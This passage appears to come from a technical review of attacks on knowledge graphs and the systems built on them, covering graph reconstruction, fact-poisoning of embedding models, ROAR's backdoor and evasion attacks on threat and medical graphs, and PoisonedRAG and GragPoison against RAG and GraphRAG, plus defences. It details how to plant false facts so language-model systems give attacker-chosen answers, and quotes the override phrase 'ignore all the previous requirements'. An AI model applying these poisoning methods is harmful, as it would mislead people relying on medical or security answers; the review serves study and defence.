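The attacker knew only some of the 122 triples for "specialization of", so the classifier had little to learn from. The search for similar relations also requires a minimum number of shared entities, to rule out chance overlaps, and a relation this small can rarely reach that minimum. The 0% result is weak evidence in itself, since one correct guess among the three heads would have raised it to 33%.

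*Exposed by Design* (Harrouche, Alborch and Önen, 2026), a second paper from the same group, assumes an attacker with less information. The attacker doesn't know the names of the relation types either, and sees only 20% of the links they are trying to recover. The tests cover three graphs: FB15k-237, a sparser graph of facts from the web with about 75,000 entities, and a biomedical graph with about a million.

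The first attack predicts only whether an entity has a hidden link of a given type, using the number of the entity's outgoing neighbours and the number of different relation types among its outgoing links. It scored around 90% on all three graphs, on a metric similar to average precision. Part of that success may come from how Harrouche and colleagues chose the training data. Their examples of entities without the link all had at least as many outgoing neighbours as the average entity with it, and the number of outgoing neighbours is one of the attack's two features.

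The second attack identifies the entity at the other end of the link and reached an MRR of up to 0.80. In both attacks, looking two links out instead of one helped very little. The third attack tries to rebuild the hidden part of the graph as a whole. For each entity, it finds the 120 others with the most similar surroundings and predicts the hidden links by a vote over their known links. This recovered up to 45% of the hidden graph. In this attack, though, results improved with each step out to three links.

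These are privacy attacks. They read the graph and insert nothing.

An attacker can also recover parts of a private graph through its query interface. In *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us*, Xi (2025) showed this on a cybersecurity graph, where 500,000 queries revealed 90% of the hidden facts and 82% of the reconstructed facts were correct. The interface never named hidden entities, but it still used them to compute its answers. For example, if someone asks how to counter malware that targets a certain program and gets a confident answer, some piece of malware must link the program to the countermeasure, even though its name stays hidden. Xi argues that structure recovered this way is enough to create poisoned knowledge without the names, but leaves that step to later work.

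### From hidden links to false ones

Xi is probably right, although this is an inference from the privacy results. A classifier that can tell genre links from other pairs can also score a link that nobody has added yet. If the pair scores highly, its degrees, link counts and shared neighbours resemble those of a real link, and a check based on such features would be unlikely to reject it.

The pairs with the highest scores are also the most likely to be true, which is a problem for the attacker. If an attacker added the classifier's first choice for each of the 563 films, about three in four additions would be correct and would repair the graph. The attacker needs a false pair that looks correct.

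Counting links can also sometimes help an attacker without names tell that a new fact is false. In the film graph, nobody has more than one "born in" link. If the same is true of thousands of people in a larger graph, the attacker can conclude that the relation allows only one value, even if they know it only as r1. The graph already links e8 to e5 by r1, so the triple (e8, r1, e3) is almost certainly false. (With the names restored, it moves Al Pacino's birthplace from New York to Detroit.) But the same regularity gives the graph's owner an easy test, because a person with two birthplaces stands out. A second genre for a film would attract less attention, because films can have several, but it might also be true.

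A false fact that agrees with everything around it is hard to notice, but it also hardly shifts an embedding model's vectors. This is another drawback of a good fit, though not when the target is software that simply looks facts up.

Hiding names could even make a question-answering system easier to mislead. A language model that receives the triple (Heat, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola) may reject it if the model's training data identified Michael Mann as the director of *Heat*. The privacy system of Ning and colleagues would show the model only (e2, directed by, e6), so the model could not detect the error this way. This is also an inference from how the system works, not a measured result.

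The rule-based attack AnyBURL is direct evidence that an attacker doesn't need names to poison embedding models. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) presents the attack, which removes or alters one of the facts that, together with the most confident rule, explain a prediction. It would pick the same facts if a number replaced every name, so it is a useful baseline for attacks that make more use of meaning.

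### Facts that fit the schema

Facts that damage an embedding model can look absurd to a person, as with the symmetry attack's triple (Marlon Brando, starring, Heat). You, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *MaSS* that earlier attacks would fail in practice because they ignored whether the added facts made sense and required access to the model. Their attacker contributes facts to an open graph and knows nothing about the model later trained on it.

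To make the model predict a particular false fact, the attacker adds an "indicative path", a chain of facts between the two entities that makes the false fact seem to follow. For example, if the graph already places Lyon in France, an attacker could add that Al Pacino was born in Lyon to make a model predict that he was born in France. This resembles the composition attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but the attacker has no relation vectors to use. According to the theory behind *MaSS*, the attack's chance of success without access to the model depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. The attack therefore searches for plausible paths that satisfy "semantic constraints" and are stealthy, which You and colleagues define as leaving the model's other predictions intact. They tested the attack on six embedding models and found it effective and stealthy.

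*Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a survey by Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2024), explains that the "semantic constraints" in *MaSS* concern each relation's domain and range, not the meaning of names. The domain is the kind of entity at which a relation may start, and the range is the kind at which it may end. Both belong to the schema. They rule out a film that stars in an actor, but not an actor born in the wrong city. An attacker could also estimate them without names, by grouping entities that have the same kinds of link. *MaSS* therefore supports the value of knowing the schema, but provides little evidence about the value of knowing that e8 is Al Pacino.

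### Letting a language model choose

Li and colleagues' attack, LLMAtKGE, does use names. The attacker has no access to the embedding model and can again make only one change per target.

To choose which fact to delete, the attacker starts with all the facts that share an entity with the target. A language model turns the wording of each fact into a vector, and the attacker shortlists the facts whose vectors are most similar to the target's. Another language model receives the shortlist as a multiple-choice question and picks the fact whose removal should do the most harm, giving its reasons. The prompt can also include a worked example and descriptions of the entities.

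To make an addition, the attacker takes a fact that supports the target and replaces one of its entities with a misleading one. The candidates are entities two or three links away from the target. The attacker selects 30 of them with each of three standard measures of how central an entity is to the network. Because the selections overlap, this leaves an average of 46 candidates on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237. This shortlist depends only on structure, and the language model then uses the names to choose from it.

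The table compares the MRR on the targets after random changes, after the rule-based attack and after LLMAtKGE. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Graph | Model | Deletion: random | Deletion: rules | Deletion: LLMAtKGE | Addition: random | Addition: rules | Addition: LLMAtKGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
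| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

LLMAtKGE does better than the rules in nine of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in two. Its clearest advantage is in deletions on WN18RR, where it lowers the score of every model except TransE by 0.08 to 0.10 more than the rules do. The rules do much better against TransE.

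The evidence for additions is mixed. On WN18RR, the rules clearly outperform the language model against DistMult and ComplEx, and the two methods perform almost equally against the other two models. On FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE leads by 0.09 against TransE and 0.04 against ConvE, but random additions do about as well as either method against DistMult and ComplEx.

Much of the drop in scores after random changes on FB15k-237 probably comes from retraining. Every target originally ranked first, so the MRR started at 1, and one random deletion could hardly lower it to 0.66 by itself. Li and colleagues selected facts that happened to rank first, and some of these would lose their place in any new training run. Small differences between attacks on this graph therefore mean little.

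An earlier method, PLM-Attack, also combines wording with structure. It encodes the text of the facts with a smaller language model and explores the graph by random walks. On FB15k-237, it made the most damaging deletions against DistMult and ComplEx, leaving them with scores of 0.57 and 0.60. But its additions on WN18RR were weaker than the rule-based ones against all four models and left DistMult at 0.94.

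Even where LLMAtKGE outperforms the rules, names may not be the only reason. Li and colleagues also gave the language model that compiles the deletion shortlist information about structure, by training it to judge whether triples are true and supplying it with vectors that summarise each entity's surroundings several links out. The advantage could come from the names, this extra information or the language model's reasoning.

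In one ablation, an experiment that removes a component to see what it contributes, they varied the prompt for deletions on WN18RR. The figures are again MRR.

| Added to the prompt | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Entity descriptions | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Worked example | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

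Descriptions weakened the attack in every case but one, TransE with a worked example. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model already knew the English words in WN18RR from its training, and that the shortlist had already used the descriptions. All four prompts contain the entity names, so the experiment doesn't test how the attack would do with numbers in their place. The WN18RR deletion scores in the main comparison match whichever of the last two prompts worked better against each model, which gives LLMAtKGE a slight advantage.

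In another ablation, the attack skips the multiple-choice question and deletes the top-ranked fact on the shortlist. Including the descriptions when ranking the facts made this attack considerably stronger on WN18RR but made little difference on FB15k-237, where entities have many more links. Descriptions seem to help most when entities have few links.

Similar wording can also be misleading. For the fact linking "feverish" and "pyrexia", the most damaging deletion was the same fact in reverse. Using wording alone, the language model ranked that reverse fact third on the shortlist, behind two facts about the similar word "pyrectic". After the training on structure, it ranked the reverse fact first.

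For the addition against the same target, the language model chose "unfitness" from 15 candidates and linked it to "feverish". It reasoned that unfitness is close in meaning to being unwell but has a different adjective, "unfit", which should confuse the embedding model. But the embedding model receives only identifiers, which carry no information about the word "unfit". Any harm the false fact does comes from its position in the graph. The wording of a false fact can directly affect the attacked system only if that system reads it, as when a language model answers questions from a graph or an agent decides how far to trust what it finds there.

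## Attacking threat-intelligence and medical graphs with a partial copy

In the poisoning attacks described so far, the attacker can read the whole graph. Someone targeting a security company's private graph is unlikely to have that access, but may be able to collect many of the same facts from the public reports the company uses. Xi and colleagues designed their attack, ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations), for this situation. The attacker builds a surrogate graph that shares only some of the real graph's facts, trains a surrogate model on it, and uses both to choose what to add to the real graph.

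### Answering a question in several steps

ROAR targets software that answers more complex questions than link prediction does. In one example, a security analyst asks how to counter the malware that targets BusyBox (a set of software tools common in small connected devices) and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic. The malware is probably Mirai, and the answer is to reset the device's credentials. The analyst names two entities, BusyBox and DDoS, which are called anchors, and the software must find the malware and the countermeasure.

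A program could follow the links one by one, but the work can grow exponentially with the size of the question, and a single missing link can hide the answer. Embedding methods instead turn the whole question into a vector and return the entities closest to it. One such method, GQE, from *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (2018), has two operations. Projection follows a relation from one entity to the next, and intersection combines two conditions. The simplest form of projection, which *Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Databases* (2023) uses, adds the relation's vector to the current vector, as in TransE.

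In a made-up two-dimensional example, BusyBox is at (0, 0) and DDoS at (4, 0). The relation "targeted by" is (2, 2), "launched by" is (−2, 2) and "mitigated by" is (3, 0). Adding "targeted by" to the anchor BusyBox, or "launched by" to the anchor DDoS, gives (2, 2), the position of Mirai. Adding "mitigated by" to Mirai gives (5, 2), the position of "credential reset". The real systems follow the same steps but use trained neural networks for both operations.

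Another method, *Query2box* (2020), represents a question as a box instead of a point, so the box can represent a set of entities. Projection shifts and resizes the box. *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey, points out that neither method is faithful to strict deduction and both can miss answers that follow logically from the facts. An attacker can also exploit this, because a correct answer can drop in the ranking while every fact supporting it remains in the graph.

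### Finding the vectors first, then the facts

The attacker wants every question about how to counter malware that targets BusyBox to get the answer "credential reset". Resetting credentials would be useless against Brickerbot, which targets BusyBox and launches permanent denial-of-service (PDoS) attacks. The attacker can't directly calculate which facts would produce this result, because a fact is either in the graph or not. ROAR starts with vectors instead, because they can be changed by small amounts.

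In the first stage, the attacker samples questions from the surrogate graph and adjusts the vectors of the anchor and its neighbours, holding all others fixed, to minimise

average distance from the target questions to the wanted answer + λ × average distance from other questions to their correct answers

The second term keeps the attack from disturbing other questions, and the weight λ sets how much that matters. In the example, PDoS is at (4, 4) and the correct countermeasure to Brickerbot is at (5, 4). Moving BusyBox down by 3 changes the answer to the PDoS question as follows, if intersection is a simple average:

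| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BusyBox | (0, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Malware that targets BusyBox | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Malware that launches PDoS attacks | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| Malware that does both | (2, 4) | (2, 2.5) |
| Countermeasure | (5, 4) | (5, 2.5) |

The result is now closer to "credential reset" at (5, 2) than to the correct answer. The DDoS question still gets "credential reset" because its vector moves only to (5, 0.5).

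In the second stage, the attacker looks for facts that would keep BusyBox in its new position. Each candidate gets a fitness score, calculated like TransE's plausibility score. Adding the "targeted by" vector to (0, −3) gives (2, −1), so a link to a piece of malware at (2, 0) has a fitness of −1, while one to Mirai has −3. The attacker adds the highest-scoring candidates, up to 100 by default. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' direct attack, this one does not take into account how well a fact fitted before the move.

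### The plausibility rule

The threat graph in the experiments has about 178,000 entities and 23 relation types, so a single entity could be the head of about four million possible facts. Many would be absurd, so ROAR lets the attacker add a fact only if its relation already occurs between entities of the same two categories. (DDoS, launched by, Brickerbot) passes because the graph already links other attacks to malware in this way. In the film graph, (Heat, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola) would pass, but (Marlon Brando, starring, Heat) would not, because no "starring" link leads from a person to a film.

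This is knowledge of the schema. To apply the rule, the attacker needs no entity names, only each entity's category, which the graph may include or the attacker may infer from its links. The attacker also doesn't need a complete graph. Every pairing of categories in the surrogate also occurs in the real graph, so missing facts can only make the rule stricter. The threat graph averages about 43,000 facts per relation type, so a random half of them would probably contain nearly every pairing.

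The rest of the search doesn't use names either. An attacker who sees only identifiers often can't tell whether a new fact is false, but this hardly matters in ROAR, because the attacker chooses facts for their effect on the vectors. Some of the chosen facts might be true, and adding one that the real graph already contains achieves nothing.

The attacker first needs names to choose which questions to attack and which answer to promote. For the Freebase graph, Xi and colleagues picked the anchor /m/027f2w and the answer /m/04v2r51. An attacker could run the whole calculation with these identifiers, but would need names to know that they stand for "Doctor of Medicine" and *The Communist Manifesto*. The attacker would also need names if the only way to add a fact were to publish a false threat report, because the report has to name its subject. Xi and colleagues add the facts directly to the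 graph and don't test that step.

### Misleading the question

ROAR's second route is an evasion attack, which changes the analyst's question instead of poisoning the graph. The attacker can't edit the question directly, but can repackage malware so that it shows additional behaviour, which the analyst may then include as evidence.

The attacker again starts with vectors and calculates which extra condition would bring the question closest to the wanted answer. The attacker then searches backwards through the surrogate graph for matching evidence. From "credential reset", the search might reach Miori, malware that this measure counters, and then remote code execution, a type of attack that Miori launches. If Brickerbot also appears to carry out such attacks, the analyst will ask about malware that targets BusyBox and launches both PDoS and remote code execution attacks. The question never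 mentions Miori, but the added condition moves the question's vector towards Miori's countermeasure. By default, the attacker may add two such conditions.

An attacker can also combine the two routes by choosing facts to add, updating the surrogate model, choosing misleading evidence that suits the updated model, and repeating these steps until the choices stop changing.

### Results on four graphs

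Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a threat graph of software vulnerabilities and countermeasures, a medical graph of 5.6 million facts, and two general graphs drawn from Freebase and WordNet. They embedded the threat graph with Query2Box, the medical graph with GQE, and the general graphs with KG2E, which represents entities as probability distributions. The attacker's surrogate graph contained 70% of the facts in the threat graph and 50% of the facts in each of the others. The attacker knew the type of embedding but not the network's architecture or training questions.

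Each attack had a trigger, such as any question about a vulnerability in Google Chrome or a diagnosis involving a sore throat. In the backdoor attack, the attacker wanted the system to give a particular answer that the clean system ranked low. The table shows how often that answer reached the top five.

| Question | No attack | Added facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
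| Countermeasure | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Freebase | 0% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| WordNet | 0% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

The paper's introduction describes the 97% as an attack success rate, but it is a Hits@5 figure. The MRR for the same attack was 0.71. Together, these figures imply that the attacker's chosen treatment ranked first for between 44% and 65% of the questions. That is still a serious failure in a medical system, but a doctor reading all five suggestions would often have seen a different treatment ranked first.

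The other kind of attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer. (Xi and colleagues call only this kind "targeted", although both kinds aim at chosen questions.) For this kind, the table shows how often the correct answer stayed in the top five, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Question | No attack | Added facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 98% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
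| Countermeasure | 91% | 61% | 11% | 6% |
| Diagnosis | 66% | 44% | 19% | 1% |
| Treatment | 78% | 68% | 60% | 45% |
| Freebase | 67% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| WordNet | 88% | 61% | 44% | 30% |

Misleading evidence did more damage than added facts in every row of both tables. The attacker can tailor evidence to each question, whereas the same added facts have to work for all of them. But this comparison assumes that the analyst includes whatever evidence the attacker plants.

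Treatments were the easiest answers to promote and the hardest to displace. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the medical graph, where each treatment is connected to 16.2 diagnoses on average. Countermeasures in the threat graph are connected to an average of 0.64 vulnerabilities each.

Xi and colleagues also adapted two earlier attacks on link prediction, which only pull the anchor towards the answer the attacker wants. The stronger one got that answer into the top five for 4% to 36% of questions, compared with 37% to 86% for ROAR's added facts. ROAR did better because its attacker tries out whole questions on the surrogate. On questions without the trigger, ROAR lowered MRR and Hits@5 by at most 0.05, while one of the earlier attacks lowered MRR by up to 0.12.

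A hundred facts are about 0.01% of the threat graph. In some of the backdoor tests, adding 200 facts was less effective than adding 100. The attacker picks each fact separately, so the added facts can weaken each other's effect.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the structure of the question. Each additional condition makes a question harder to attack because more evidence points to the correct answer. Long chains of relations make the attack easier because small errors build up along the chain, and the attacker's short trigger then has more influence.

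The attack also worked on questions that depended on entities missing from the graph, such as vulnerabilities too new to be recorded. After Xi and colleagues removed a quarter of the vulnerabilities, adding facts still raised Hits@5 for the attacker's chosen countermeasure by 50 percentage points on questions about the missing vulnerabilities.

### How much the attacker has to know

In the Freebase backdoor test, reducing the attacker's surrogate from 100% to 50% of the real graph's facts lowered Hits@5 by less than 0.15. The attack weakened sharply only when the share fell below about 30%. On the threat graph, the attacker needed a larger share of the facts, with little change down to 70% and a sharp drop below 50%.

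These thresholds probably understate the overlap a real attacker would need. Xi and colleagues made each surrogate by deleting random facts from the real graph, so the remaining facts were accurate and spread evenly over every topic. A copy assembled from public reports would cover some topics well and miss others entirely, and it would contain errors and facts that the real graph lacks. If it lacked the anchor's neighbourhood, its overall overlap with the real graph would poorly predict the attacker's chances.

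An attacker with no copy of the graph might build one by querying the system, starting from a few known entities and asking what each relation leads to. Xi and colleagues left this for later work. Xi's extraction attack on a cybersecurity graph suggests that a query interface can supply more than enough of the graph.

Knowing which model the system uses seems to matter more than having the second half of the graph. In one experiment, the attacker prepared the attack with GQE against a system that used Query2Box, or the other way round. The table shows how many percentage points the backdoor attack added to Hits@5 for the answer the attacker wanted.

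| Question | Added facts: same type of model | Added facts: different type | Both routes: same type | Both routes: different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 50 | 14 | 66 | 34 |
| Countermeasure | 55 | 22 | 68 | 40 |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 15 | 50 | 31 |
| Treatment | 76 | 50 | 87 | 59 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR remains effective across models, which is fair for the combined attack. But added facts alone lost between a third and almost three quarters of their effect when they were built with the wrong type of model. When the attacker's goal was any wrong answer, these facts lowered the correct answer's Hits@5 by only 3 to 12 points.

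Smaller differences between the models matter much less. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the work, varied vector length and network depth but kept the same type of model. Added facts then raised the wanted vulnerability's MRR by 0.48 to 0.50, compared with 0.53 when the models matched. So an attacker with half the graph still needs a good guess about the type of model, but doesn't need to know its details.

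### Two defences and their cost

The first defence Xi and colleagues tried was filtering out suspicious facts. The graph's owner calculates the fitness of every fact, removes those with the lowest scores and retrains the model. The table shows how much this reduces Hits@5 on questions without the trigger.

| Question | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 100% | 93% | 72% |
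| Diagnosis | 87% | 84% | 67% |
| Freebase | 70% | 66% | 48% |

Light filtering did little to weaken the attack. Raising the share of facts filtered out from 10% to 30% lowered the Hits@5 of the backdoor attack with added facts by 23 percentage points on vulnerability questions, but it also lowered accuracy on other vulnerability questions by 21 points. It also meant deleting about 300,000 facts from the threat graph to remove at most 100 poisoned ones.

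This poor result probably occurs because the defender looks for facts with low scores, while the attacker chose facts that score high on the same measure. Training on the poisoned graph then adjusts the vectors to fit the added facts even better. Genuine but unusual facts have no such advantage, so the filter removes many of them.

Filtering is less harmful to accuracy in a dense graph. In the 2021 experiments, removing up to 10% of the facts slightly reduced accuracy on a threat graph with a density of 8.7, but slightly improved it on a drug graph with a density of 120.8. Filtering weakened the attack only a little on either graph.

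In the second defence, adversarial training, the defender creates a version of each training question with misleading conditions and teaches the model to give the original answer. This weakened backdoor attacks, especially when the defender trained on more misleading conditions than the attacker used. It was much less effective when the attacker would accept any wrong answer, which gives the attacker more ways to succeed. It can't counter attacks that only add facts to the graph, because they leave the question unchanged.

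The 2021 version reported the opposite, with adversarial training working best against attacks meant to produce any wrong answer, possibly because the defender in those experiments trained on questions designed for that goal. Only the 2021 version reports how much this defence reduces accuracy. On the threat graph, NDCG@5, which rates the order of the top five answers, fell by more than 0.19. On the drug graph, Hits@1 fell by more than 0.11.

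Combining the defences gave a better trade-off. Xi, Pang and colleagues removed only 1% of the facts and added adversarial training. Together, these changes lowered accuracy by 0.02 on the threat graph and raised it by 0.04 on the drug graph. On vulnerability questions, they reduced the effect of the combined backdoor attack from 0.99 to 0.73, but reduced the effect of poisoning the graph with added facts alone by just 0.05. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

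### From query embeddings to language models

ROAR's success rates were measured on a type of system that was current in 2023. GQE, Query2Box and KG2E take questions in a formal notation, and added facts affect them only through retraining. A language model that reads facts from a graph doesn't have the vectors that the attacker moves in these systems, so the search would need a different first stage. The surrogate graph and the plausibility rule don't depend on the type of system in this way.

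Security companies still collect facts from open sources. *AuthRank* (2025) describes threat-intelligence software in which language models read reports and extract signs of an attack, and warns that adversaries can easily place falsified reports in open feeds. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) uses medical and cybersecurity data to test a later attack on a system where a language model builds the graph.

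Newer systems can also be sensitive to changes in the question, although for different reasons. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) studied GNN-RAG, which retrieves the part of a graph around the entities in a question, uses a neural network to find candidate answers there, and passes them to a language model. They had a language model restructure each question, for example by reversing the order of its steps or adding a distracting condition, and kept only versions with the same correct answer. On a set of multi-step questions, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 0.68%.

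For this attack, the attacker only needs to be able to reword a question and doesn't need a copy of the graph. When Kumar and Mishra gave the neural network the part of the graph retrieved for the original wording, accuracy returned to 52.76%, so they attribute the failure to retrieval. The large drop in accuracy is surprising because the parts retrieved before and after rewording were very similar, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.885. A different system, which retrieves facts by matching patterns of relations, still ranked a correct answer first for 59.2% of the restructured questions.

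## Poisoning the documents from which a graph is built

In the ROAR experiments, the attacker added false facts directly to the graph. When a language model builds the graph from documents, the attacker has to plant a false claim in the text instead, and the model must extract it before the software can retrieve it. Research on this kind of attack began with collections of text that had no graph.

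### Two conditions for a planted passage

In ordinary RAG, the software turns the question and every passage in a collection into vectors. It then gives the language model the few passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that makes such a system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker to a question the attacker has also chosen. The attacker adds a few passages to the collection but can't read the rest of it or query the language model.

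A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The software must select it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). Improving a passage for one condition can make it worse for the other. For example, a copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer.

Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. A language model writes a text of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, and the attacker checks that a model given only this text produces that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker generates another, but two or three attempts are usually enough. The attacker then puts the target question in front of the text. For the film example, the passage would begin "Who directed Heat?" and then credit Francis Ford Coppola. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters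 can optimise the opening words instead, but copying the question worked about as well.

The table shows what each part contributes when the attacker plants five passages per question and the language model is Google's PaLM 2. Natural Questions is a set of questions with a collection of 2.7 million texts, and HotpotQA is another with 5.2 million.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: passages retrieved | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: passages retrieved | HotpotQA: success |
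|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Supporting text only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

On HotpotQA the copied question was unnecessary, because the supporting text already resembled the question closely enough.

These rates come from an extreme case in which the software retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so almost all the text the model received was false. The attack succeeded less often when the software retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. It also succeeded less often against two systems that assess what they retrieve (73% to 87%) and against an agent that searched in several steps (52% to 72%).

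The defences of the time did little to stop the attack. Rewording each question before retrieval lowered the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset from 97% to 87%. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, didn't separate planted passages from genuine ones, because a language model had written the planted passages fluently. Removing duplicate passages had no effect.

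### How documents become a graph

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG for questions about a whole collection of documents. A handful of passages can't answer a question about the collection's main themes, an example from *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025).

The software splits the documents into chunks, and a language model extracts the entities in each chunk and the relations between them, describing each in a sentence or more. The software merges the results into one graph and divides it into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities. A language model then summarises each community, starting with the smallest.

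Unlike the graphs in the earlier attacks, this one consists of text throughout, so an attacker can't work with bare identifiers.

GraphRAG can search the graph in two ways. Global search uses the community summaries to answer the question. Local search starts with the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question, then collects the relations attached to them. Relations between two selected entities come first, followed by those that lead to other entities, and within each group the software gives priority to entities with many links. Local search also adds some of the original text and the summaries of communities that contain many of the selected entities.

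LightRAG, a simpler alternative, searches entities, relations and chunks of text together.

### Where planted passages lose force

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues attacked plain RAG, GraphRAG and LightRAG with PoisonedRAG. They used four sets of about 300 questions, most of which take two links to answer. One question is how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. The graph links Stuxnet to DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program, and links DLL injection to a countermeasure.

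| Questions | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The attack succeeded less often against both graph systems on every set of questions. The success rates for all three systems are probably too high, though, because any wrong answer counts as a success, including one the system would have given without the attack.

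Liang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop. The language model that builds the graph may leave out the planted claim. If the same chunk also contains the true account, the model tends to describe the true one. And a claim that does enter the graph may rank too low for the software to retrieve it. For example, a planted passage might say that user training protects against Stuxnet. This creates an entity called "User Training" with hardly any links, while "DLL Injection" has many, so the software ranks the true relation higher. The experiment didn't measure these effects separately. (An attacker who can insert triples into a finished graph avoids the first two.)

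*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later attack, adds that the copied question no longer helps the attacker. It helps a passage rank well in plain RAG but states no complete fact, so the model has nothing to extract from it for the graph. The rest of the passage often forms a small community disconnected from the main graph. Hidden instructions such as "ignore all the previous requirements" don't enter the graph either, since they contain no entities or relations.

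Some of the planted wording can still reach the language model, because GraphRAG's local search and LightRAG both give it some of the original text along with information from the graph. This may be why PoisonedRAG still succeeded more than half the time.

### One false relation for many questions

Liang and colleagues designed their own attack, GragPoison, around the way GraphRAG ranks facts. The attacker plants a false relation on which several questions depend, instead of a separate wrong answer to each question. For example, the questions of how to detect Stuxnet and how to mitigate it both depend on which technique it uses. If the graph contains the wrong technique, both questions may get wrong answers.

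The attacker starts with a list of target questions and asks a language model to break each one into steps. For the two Stuxnet questions, the common step is that Stuxnet uses some attack technique. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats this until every question depends on at least one chosen relation.

Next, the attacker replaces the entity at the end of each chosen relation with a similar one. In this example, process hollowing, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate process, replaces DLL injection. The planted sentence otherwise keeps the wording of the true one, so it resembles the same questions as the true one does. The false relation alone would leave an obvious contradiction in the graph, so the attacker adds that Stuxnet stopped using DLL injection after a certain date and now uses process hollowing because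 of an update.

Finally, the attacker adds supporting relations. One planted text says that monitoring process creation can detect process hollowing, which Stuxnet uses. This gives the false technique another link and also connects the new entity to Stuxnet. By default, the attacker writes three versions of the false relation and adds five supporting entities. The false technique then ranks higher in retrieval, and its community contains more of the entities that the software selects.

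### Structure inferred from questions

The attacker in these tests never sees the graph or the documents behind it. Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which part of the graph each question uses, to find out how much this knowledge matters. The table compares the two attackers' success rates against GraphRAG when GPT-4o writes the planted text. The last two columns give the amount of text per question in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

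| Questions | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison, graph inferred | GragPoison, graph known | Text: PoisonedRAG | Text: GragPoison, graph inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 148 | 122 |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 81.1% | 154 | 105 |
| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 83.5% | 165 | 133 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.4% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 138 | 117 |

Knowing the graph added only two to eight percentage points. The attacker's language model could infer most of the necessary structure from the questions. For example, a question about mitigating Stuxnet names one entity and implies the relations that lead to the answer.

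The test made this inference easier than it might be in practice. A language model had written most of the questions from two-link paths in GraphRAG's own graph, and the attacker's prompt included the fact that each question followed a path from one entity through a second to a third. Real users ask vaguer questions, some of which don't correspond to any path. The subjects also included well-known malware, diseases and places, and the training data for the attacker's model probably contained a lot about them. It would contain much less about a company's internal projects.

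GragPoison also requires the attacker to know in advance what people will ask. This requirement replaces the need to know the graph, and may be just as hard to meet.

The quality of the attacker's language model matters too. With the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B, GragPoison's success rate fell to 58.7% on the geography questions, largely because the model misidentified the entities and relations in them. On the cybersecurity questions, however, the attack succeeded more often without the graph (96.9%) than with it (92.0%). This odd result suggests that differences of a few points in these experiments may be due to chance.

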